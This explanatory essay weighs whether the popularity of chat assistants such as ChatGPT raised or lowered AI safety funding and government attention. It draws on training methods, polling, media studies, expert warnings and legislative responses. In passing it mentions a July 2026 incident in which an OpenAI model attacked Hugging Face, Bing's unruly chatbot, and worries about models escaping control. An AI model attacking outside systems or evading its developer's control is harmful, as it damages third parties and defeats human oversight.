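# Chat assistants' popularity and its effect on AI safety funding and government attention

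## Chat assistants, feedback training and the dispute about their effect

A chat assistant is a language model trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made chat assistants famous. Claude, from the rival company Anthropic, is another. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have argued since ChatGPT's release over whether this fame helped or hurt their cause. It may have brought public worry, government attention and research money, but it may also have attracted investors and competitors who sped up the development of the systems these people fear.

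Safety researchers did much to develop the training method behind ChatGPT, which is part of what makes the argument uncomfortable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the years he had spent on the method at OpenAI. He argued that many of the more ambitious plans for controlling AI also depend on learning from costly human judgements, and that around 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version was impractical. In his view, someone had to build it before anyone could study where it fails. His critics replied that the work had also helped to start a commercial boom.

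### From predicting text to answering requests

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers adjust a language model until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of web pages and other writing. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

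A large part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described the version that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and called the improved models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the human input.

The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. Then came the comparisons. Contractors saw between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise judgements, so 33,000 prompts went a long way. On these judgements the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. They fitted the scores so that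 the gap between two answers predicts which one a person would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even chances, and a lead of one point means a probability of about 73%.

In the last step, the model writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. This step involves no human labelling. A penalty keeps the model close to the earlier version trained by imitation, because the reward model only approximates human taste and optimising too hard for its scores produces badly written answers that still score well.

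The training had a large effect for the amount of computing it used. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the ordinary GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where every statement should come from a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest version used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining had taken. Ouyang and colleagues saw this as good news for safety, since companies will adopt a technique that needs so little computing. The same results also made the technique very attractive commercially. However, the ratings came from a small group whose members agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In most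 cases the models also still followed instructions that could lead to harm.

### Letting a model do the comparing

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed how a model's judgements could replace many of them. The "constitution" is a short list of written principles; Anthropic's researchers used 16.

They began with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They then instructed the model to criticize its reply against one of the principles and rewrite it, up to four times. They trained a fresh model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, this new model produced two replies to each prompt. They gave both replies to a separate model with a randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to pick the reply that a wise, ethical and polite person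 would more likely give. The probabilities that model assigned to the two replies became the label. As before, they trained a reward model on the labels and then trained the assistant against it.

Constitutional AI, still the best-known form of AI feedback training, replaced only some of the human feedback. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 comparisons by AI to teach harmlessness and 135,296 comparisons by humans to teach helpfulness.

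In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested whether AI judgements are as good as human ones. They trained one model on human preferences and another on AI preferences, then asked people to judge the results. People preferred the two models' summaries equally often. In helpful dialogue, they preferred the model trained on AI preferences 52% of the time, too close to half to count as a difference. Raters found 88% of its replies harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human preferences. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

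The price gap between human and AI comparisons has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. The lower price has let people experiment who could not afford to before. Companies still pay for human data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not systematically skewed, while AI labels are consistent but carry the judging model's biases. Feedback training of either kind is now one part of a longer process that also includes rewarding models for getting checkable answers right.

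### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview", meant to collect users' feedback and reveal the model's weaknesses. The company had started with a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022, then trained it further using InstructGPT's methods with small changes to the data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies by the model.

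Expectations inside OpenAI were low. According to an account of the launch quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), many employees did not notice the release, and the highest guess in a betting pool on the number of first-week users was 100,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days (Fortune, 2025). The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF (2023), a US technology think tank. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the bank's January estimate of 100 million monthly users and about 13 million visitors a day, the latter more than double the December level.

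Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, could trace the claim that ChatGPT gained a million users in under a week only to a tweet by Altman, who had an interest in promoting it. Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown faster, but still considered ChatGPT's growth an outlier. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, counted 1.75 million English-language posts about ChatGPT in its first four months, after removing bots and irrelevant matches, compared with about 237,000 about GPT-3 since June 2020. Sentiment towards these tools was mostly positive, with the marked exception of illustrators.

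Little of this was new to developers. Since 2020 they had been able to build GPT-3 into their own software through OpenAI's API, a paid service for sending requests to a model, and most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from the API's customers. Several commenters on Christiano's post pointed out that OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, another model trained with human feedback, to developers only days before ChatGPT. One of them found the two models roughly equal in ability.

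Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its easy access and the public's not having kept up with progress since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI would have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good dialogues, with no reward model. Oliver Habryka, his main critic in the comments, gave at least half the credit to human feedback training, because it let a company control what its chatbot would say, and unruly output had been the biggest problem with earlier attempts. His best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. But it was an outsider's guess that Microsoft had skipped the reward-model step, and careless training data could have produced the same behaviour. The effect of ChatGPT is therefore separate from the effect of human feedback training, and easier to establish.

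Training on AI feedback cannot have caused the first wave of attention to chat assistants. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was trained on human rankings, and Bai and colleagues published their paper on AI feedback that December. Cheap AI comparisons may have made it easier for later competitors to build their own assistants, so they are still relevant to competition.

### Two chains of cause and effect

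On the hopeful account, millions of people try a chat assistant and see what AI can do, and some become worried. Journalists and politicians take notice, and experts who had warned of catastrophe for years get a hearing, as when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction on 30 May 2023. Governments respond with summits, laws and safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Donors and agencies put new money into research. By the time AI becomes dangerous, more people have worked on the problem, and under better rules, than otherwise would have. A commenter on Christiano's post described the start of this sequence in early 2023, suggesting that a sudden run of disruptive AI products could make ordinary people more supportive of regulation and more willing to take talk of human-level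 AI seriously.

In the pessimistic account, the same millions of users also prove that there is a market. Investors put money into OpenAI and its rivals, cautious companies stop holding back, and new ones enter. They buy more chips, hire more researchers and train larger models, so dangerous AI arrives sooner and everyone has less time to prepare. Habryka thought the trigger was a race between Google and Microsoft. He worried about the number of companies involved as well as the speed, and expected regulation to be much harder once two firms of that size had committed themselves. How much the release shortened the time to prepare is disputed. His guess and Christiano's, both from early 2023, together range from one week to sixteen.

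Nothing prevents both accounts from being true at once. The disagreement is about sizes, and two terms are needed to state it.

**Timelines** are estimates of how long it will be until AI can match or exceed people at most important work. "Shortening timelines" usually means making that AI arrive sooner, but this loose usage can mislead because an estimate can change when the actual arrival date doesn't. Someone who tries ChatGPT and revises an estimate from thirty years to fifteen has a shorter timeline, but the revision doesn't reduce the time left to prepare.

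The **counterfactual effect** of an event is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Christiano argued that ChatGPT mattered because people badly underestimated language models, and that this error would have come to light anyway, probably with the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT's counterfactual effect is limited to the results of people noticing their error fifteen weeks sooner, which is far less than everything that came after its release. The same test must apply to benefits and harms. Crediting ChatGPT with every safety institute, but blaming it only for investment that nobody would have made otherwise, would bias the comparison in its favor, and doing the reverse would bias it against ChatGPT.

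The counterfactual effects of several causes need not add up to the total effect. If two founders start a company that neither could have started alone, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company. Similarly, a new law might have needed both a popular product and years of argument by researchers, so evidence for one cause does not count against the other.

The gains offset the loss if the world is at least as well prepared when dangerous AI arrives as it would have been at the later date when that AI would have arrived without the popular products. Preparation here means things such as working safety techniques, competent regulators and enforceable rules. A research budget counts for what it eventually yields. Because the comparison is between two different dates, a world with safety institutes in 2024 may look better than one without them that year, but the second world still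 has extra weeks or months to come. Some months are also worth more than others. Christiano expected the great majority of useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, so that they could study the actual failures. On that view, losing a month in 2023 does less harm than losing a month shortly before dangerous AI arrives.

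## Public concern and the 2023 warnings from experts

Many Americans and Britons became more worried about AI in 2023, which is the first step in the hopeful account of ChatGPT's effect. ChatGPT's own contribution to that worry is much harder to determine, because well-known researchers began issuing public warnings within four months of its release, and any poll or count of articles from later that year reflects both.

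### Danger in the news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release with those from the six months after. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, and found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842. The true increase may be somewhat smaller, since they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

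To study how the articles discussed AI, the researchers used frame semantics, a linguistic method that classifies words by the kind of situation they describe. The word "warned", for example, belongs to a frame called Warning, which includes the person giving the warning and its topic. A program labelled the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI. After ChatGPT's release, the Warning frame's share of all labelled frames tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose much less, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

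By these figures, the sites went from publishing about 50 articles a month with some language of danger to about 377. Growth in AI coverage alone would have raised the number to about 317, so readers saw more language of danger in early 2023 mainly because there were more articles about AI.

The researchers then drew 400 sentences at random from those with a danger-related frame, half from before the release and half from after it. Two people independently judged whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger. One coder's figure rose from 35% to 64%, and the other's from 31% to 67.5%. These percentages apply only to sentences that already contained language of danger, not to press coverage of AI in general. Within that sample, AI was usually neutral or part of the remedy before the release and usually the threat afterwards.

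Most of the change came from concrete misuse, such as students cheating in exams and fraudsters writing more convincing emails. Broad or unspecified threats, the category closest to extinction, also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences for one coder and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused any of this, and the claim would be hard to defend because the second half of their year includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and ends the day after the extinction statement. Some of the extra warnings in the press must have been reports of the experts' own warnings.

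In Britain, newspaper coverage of AI was still growing half a year after ChatGPT's release. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 newspaper headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and found five times as many in May as in January. They classed 37% as warnings of "impending danger", a broad category that included job losses and a headline about Elon Musk and "annihilation". Because the rise continued over five months, it seems more likely to have been caused by several events, including the launch, than by the launch alone.

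Opinion pages give a better idea of what people with some influence chose to argue about. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. They coded 31 as arguments about short-term risk, meaning concrete problems such as racial bias in facial recognition, and 11 as arguments about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential threats. The other 32 made no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term risk increased the most, and those on long-term risk increased more modestly. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. With numbers this small, one prolific author can create an apparent trend. Still, the pattern matches the one on the big English-language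 sites, where alarm also grew mostly over near-term harms.

People who tried ChatGPT seem to have been more positive about it than the people writing about it. Miyazaki and colleagues collected screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on Twitter, and found that playful conversations tended to appear in positive posts. In posts about AI in general, the topic that grew most after the release was cryptocurrency. This does not fit well with the simplest account of how chat assistants might raise concern about AI, in which using one is enough to worry people. If ChatGPT did raise concern, much of the effect may have come through the news.

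### Opinion polls across the release

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the most useful American polling series, which began before ChatGPT existed. It covers six years of answers on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited.

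Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 adults between 12 and 18 December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, and found that 38% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reported that this share had risen to 52% in a survey of 11,201 adults that ended on 6 August 2023. The share has hardly changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026, in a sample of 3,488.

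Since April 2023, the British polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 18% and 25% among 1,989 adults that November. The combined share then fell to 36% of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The latest poll, by YouGov (2026), covered 1,099 adults at the start of April 2026 and found 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, almost the same as in the first poll.

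| Date | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | – |
| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | – |
| November 2023 | – | 43% |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 45% (March–April) |

Greater awareness of AI does not seem to explain the jump in concern in 2023. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose by seven points, to 33%. But concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot, to 47%, and by 19 points among people who had heard a little, to 58%. Because those who had heard a lot were less worried, a shift from the second group to the first should have lowered overall concern. Concern may have grown because what people were hearing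 about AI had changed.

The American question about extinction was first polled after both ChatGPT's release and the pause letter, so it cannot be used to test ChatGPT's effect. A British series began earlier. In 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 17% chose robots or AI, up from 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, when YouGov (2022) polled 1,747 adults. AI was the only cause chosen more often in 2023 than in 2022. Far more people still chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%), and Britons thought an extinction event in their lifetimes no more likely than before. The results came out shortly after the extinction statement, so recent news coverage may explain part of the rise.

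In the same surveys, support for government planning was growing well before ChatGPT. In 2016, 27% of Britons thought their government should be making plans for threats from robots and AI. By February 2022 the figure had risen to 44%, an increase YouGov described as the biggest single change in the survey. It reached 64% in 2023. Support therefore rose 17 points in five and a half years, then 20 points in about 15 months. Something sped up the trend, but support would probably have kept growing without it, though more slowly.

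American concern about AI was flat from 2021 to December 2022, then rose by 14 points in under eight months. The polls date the rise fairly well, but they cannot show how much each event in that period contributed, including ChatGPT's growth, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Comparing people who used ChatGPT with people who did not would not help much, because users chose to try it and non-users read the same news. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have corrected people's view of language models by itself, a poll in August 2023 might have looked much the same even if ChatGPT had never existed.

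### Worry and priority

These polls measure how people feel about a danger once a pollster raises it. They don't measure salience, which is how readily people name an issue as important without being prompted. Salience probably matters more to politicians, because a voter who worries about AI when a pollster brings it up may still vote on the price of food.

Far more US voters expect AI to cause human extinction than treat it as a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken around the start of June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue, while a quarter expected extinction but did not rank it as one. Roughly one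 in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore ranked AI as a top issue, hardly more than the proportion among voters generally.

People with only two choices can still care about a third issue, so it is a little unfair to say they don't care about extinction risk. Many people who call extinction likely may also be expressing a general dislike of AI rather than a forecast they would act on. Either way, politicians had little reason to fear losing votes over extinction risk.

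Survey results also depend heavily on wording. In December 2025, YouGov found 75% of Britons concerned that AI "could pose a threat to humanity", a claim much easier to accept than that AI could cause extinction. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 17% thought of an apocalypse, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs and the effect on society.

Americans' worries follow a similar order. In the spring 2026 poll, YouGov found that 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 57% about declining human oversight in decision-making, and 45% about AI replacing jobs. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. A politician who wanted to respond to public concern about AI would have found plenty, but most of it was about problems other than the catastrophe that safety researchers had in mind.

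### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The experts' warnings began in earnest in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The physicist Max Tegmark initiated the letter, according to Bruinsma and colleagues, and the signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI was already offering GPT-4 to ChatGPT's paying users, so the letter did concern the technology behind a chat assistant, although it objected to the next generation of models and not to the product people were using.

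Sam Altman complained that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on the social harms of AI, and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute replied that attention should go to harms already happening. Many industry leaders did not sign the letter.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had made him one of the most respected people in the field, left Google that spring. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while he worked there. At the start of May, Hinton told The New York Times that he no longer believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In the same interview he worried about the competition between Google and Microsoft. He had changed his mind about what the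 models could do, and chat products were what the companies were competing over. This gives some support to the pessimistic account as well as the hopeful one, since the race that Habryka complained of was also one of Hinton's worries.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety kept it to 22 words, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune that longer statements can lose their core message and that people might object to small details. The statement proposed no policies, but he hoped it would lead to more thought about them.

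This approach brought in people who had not signed the pause letter. Altman and Hinton signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Signatories from outside the industry included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Musk and Wozniak did not sign this time, and nobody from Meta signed.

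Meyer thought the lack of detail partly attracted company leaders, since a vague warning makes their technology sound powerful without limiting what they can do with it. That is a fair suspicion about some of the signatories, but it doesn't explain why Hinton, who had just left his company, or McKibben signed. McKibben said that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he hoped people might deal with one such problem in time.

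The statement does not mention any product or explain its timing, and neither Hendrycks nor McKibben mentioned chatbots when explaining it to Fortune. It is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT changed experts' minds. Many signatories had been able to see language models improve from inside the field for years and did not need a public release to learn about it.

A better case for ChatGPT's importance is that it gave the experts an audience. In the news articles that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, descriptions of people making statements and of people in leadership positions took up a larger share after the release, which suggests that journalists were quoting and discussing executives, politicians and specialists more often. ChatGPT had also made Altman, previously known mainly in Silicon Valley, famous enough for his fears to be front-page news. A warning signed by the head of an obscure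 laboratory would have received less attention. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the experts' warning within days, and the government reaction soon went well beyond reassurance.

### The charge of misplaced priorities

On the day the statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that recent progress might have made a catastrophe more likely, but denied that preventing it was a global priority, a label they would reserve for problems that are urgent as well as important.

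Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand them to governments. If the signatories thought such systems were still some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance, more urgent harms should come first. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories held the second view, and pointed to inequality and the use of AI by "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" as harms that people could start to limit without a breakthrough. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling present AI.

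The reply also disputed where the danger would come from. It argued that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could do most of what people feared from a rogue system, and do it sooner. It also argued that the greatest risks from technology had so far come from the people who controlled it, and that the executives who signed had such control and favoured rules that might strengthen it. The industry has faced the same accusation over its part in AI policy ever since.

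The dilemma does not cover a danger that is distant, or of unknown date, but takes a long time to prepare for. Someone who expects a flood in ten years has an urgent problem if the flood wall will take nine years to build. The charge of hypocrisy also fails against signatories who had no data centre to close. The guess that catastrophic AI would come only after an unforeseeable advance looks less accurate now, at least as a description of what industry leaders believe, because several of them were calling for a slowdown by September 2026.

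The positive proposal from Lazar and colleagues, however, has held up well. They wanted institutions that reduce existing harms and can also deal with new ones as people learn more. Many people on the other side of the argument would welcome such institutions.

Other critics claimed more specifically that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms such as propaganda and bias. The computational linguist Emily Bender wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the real harms done by companies and not about "Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Meyer made the same complaint about both open letters. Researchers can test this claim, because it is a prediction rather than a judgement about priorities.

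For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. The researchers assigned the headlines at random, which avoids the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons.

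Extinction warnings do not seem to have distracted the public from short-term risks. Short-term risks gained the most attention in Swedish opinion pages during the months when extinction was in the headlines, and in 2026 Americans were still far more worried about fakes and jobs than about human extinction. The warnings could still have distracted ministers, officials and donors, because time and money they spend on one kind of risk are unavailable for the other, whereas a survey respondent can worry about both. Headline experiments do not test this.

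### Familiarity, and the alarm of September 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) found that by February 2026 about half of US adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them every day. One kind of fear about AI, concern about extinction, declined for a while, falling by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, more than sampling error would explain.

There is little evidence that familiarity with AI explains the fall in concern. MarketingProfs reported that in the poll where concern reached its low of 36%, it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. If familiarity reduced concern, this group should have been the least concerned. A simpler possibility is that the warnings of spring 2023 were no longer in the news.

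Public concern about AI persisted. In every Pew Research Center survey from 2023 to 2026, 50% to 52% of adults said they were more concerned than excited about it. Among adults under 30, the share kept rising, from 42% to 55%, even though most people in this age group say they use chatbots. Much of their concern seems to be about work. 73% of them now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

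In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that powerful AI escaping human control was becoming a more pressing concern.

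It is less clear that many people changed their minds. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

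Those numbers were already high before Coxon resigned. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share at 63%, or about three-quarters of those with an opinion, since another 16% were not sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question. The pollsters used different wording, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that concern fell, but these polls don't appear to show a jump either. Concern about extinction had also returned most of the way to its earlier level by June 2025, more than a year before the resignation.

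The surge of September 2026 may have made people think and talk more about AI risk without increasing the number who told pollsters they were worried. Comparing a new poll of voters' top issues with June's 6% would test this. Even a large rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon alone, or to chat assistants, because security incidents over the previous year had given people other reasons for alarm.

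## Safety institutes, summits and laws

Governments have given AI far more attention since ChatGPT's release, and Britain and the United States have set up public bodies to test the most advanced models. Few governments have passed a law that could stop a company from releasing such a model. The hopeful view of ChatGPT's effect on AI safety depends on how much of this attention led to measures firmer than speeches and voluntary promises. Speeches about AI require almost nothing of politicians, and companies can drop voluntary promises that become inconvenient.

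### How a sudden event can change policy

Political scientists have long tried to explain why governments neglect a problem for years and then act on it within months. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop more or less separately, and that policy changes when someone joins them during a short period of opportunity. A focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, can open such a period. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes and oil spills in the 1990s, added that a focusing event causes harm or points to greater future harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time.

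ChatGPT's release fits this description only in part. It was sudden, and ministers learned of it at the same time as the public. But it injured nobody, and many early users enjoyed it. It could suggest future harm only to people who already had some idea of what a better version might do. Preparation also matters in Kingdon's account, because a government can rarely invent a policy in a few months and usually picks from what officials and campaigners have ready.

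*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that a warning event changes people's minds about AI only if they already believe such an event would be a sign of danger, can recognise it quickly and can see an obvious next step. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In CeSIA's meetings with ministers' advisers, Mythos made cyberattacks easier to discuss but did little to advance the idea that people might lose control of AI, and some advisers asked whether it was all hype. CeSIA's head acknowledges having an interest in the essay's conclusion, since the think tank's work is to prepare policymakers in this way.

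The American reaction to Mythos is consistent with the essay. IFP, a Washington think tank, described how the White House hastily assembled a task force while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. It requires the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026). Agencies already had staff and powers for dealing with hacking, but they had much less in place for dealing with a model that escapes its developer's control.

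Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations. Governments can evidently react to a model the public has never used, at least now that they are watching for such models.

### Attention in legislatures

Politicians began talking about AI much more after ChatGPT's release. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland, and found a steep rise in all four, driven mainly by concerns about ethics and regulation. Its data begin eight years before the release, so they are better evidence of a change than a count that starts in 2023. Members of Congress emphasised defence, while Singapore's members connected AI with innovation and the workforce.

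Members of Congress also proposed more bills related to AI, with 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to figures quoted in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, 440% more than in 2022, and enacted 14 of them. Most of those laws dealt with particular uses such as policing, profiling and faked political advertisements.

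Hatz and colleagues also put the same questions to elected officials in US counties, cities and townships before and after ChatGPT's release, surveying 524 in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

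This is a large change for one year, but ChatGPT's release was not the only event that came before the second survey, a weakness it shares with that summer's opinion polls. The researchers say they cannot rule out other influences. Despite the support for regulation, most officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make one.

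More recent counts suggest that legislators still seldom discuss AI, and that safety is a small part of what they say about it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for discussion of AI and work. Such speeches became more common each year but still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were for investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and 21.8% were for regulating or restricting it. Most of the rest concerned training. Parties in government leaned further towards adoption than parties in opposition. The study has no figures from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show what ChatGPT changed, and it does not cover speeches about catastrophe.

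Very few politicians have taken up the danger that most concerns safety researchers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that by mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work), up from only a handful in early 2023. The essay gives a doubling time of about five and a half months, but growth from a handful to 40 in just over three years is closer to one doubling a year. It counts only about three members who push for safety even when doing so hurts them somewhat politically.

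The same essay reports a search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words misses people who describe the same fear differently. A reader's recount found that about 7% raised something like loss of control, which is still a small share among organisations that cared enough about AI governance to write in.

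Congress became more interested in AI in September 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, prompted largely by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about a July incident in which one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. These events come much closer to Birkland's definition than a product launch does, because something had gone wrong and people could see who was responsible.

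### Britain changes course

Britain is the best case for the claim that ChatGPT's popularity led to government action on safety. Of the public events that people usually credit with the alarm of 2023, only ChatGPT's release came early enough to explain the decision to create the Foundation Model Taskforce. Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce on 13 March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy, a day before GPT-4 came out. It announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, almost five months after ChatGPT's release. The pause letter of 22 March may have influenced the amount, but the extinction statement came out too late to do so, on 30 May.

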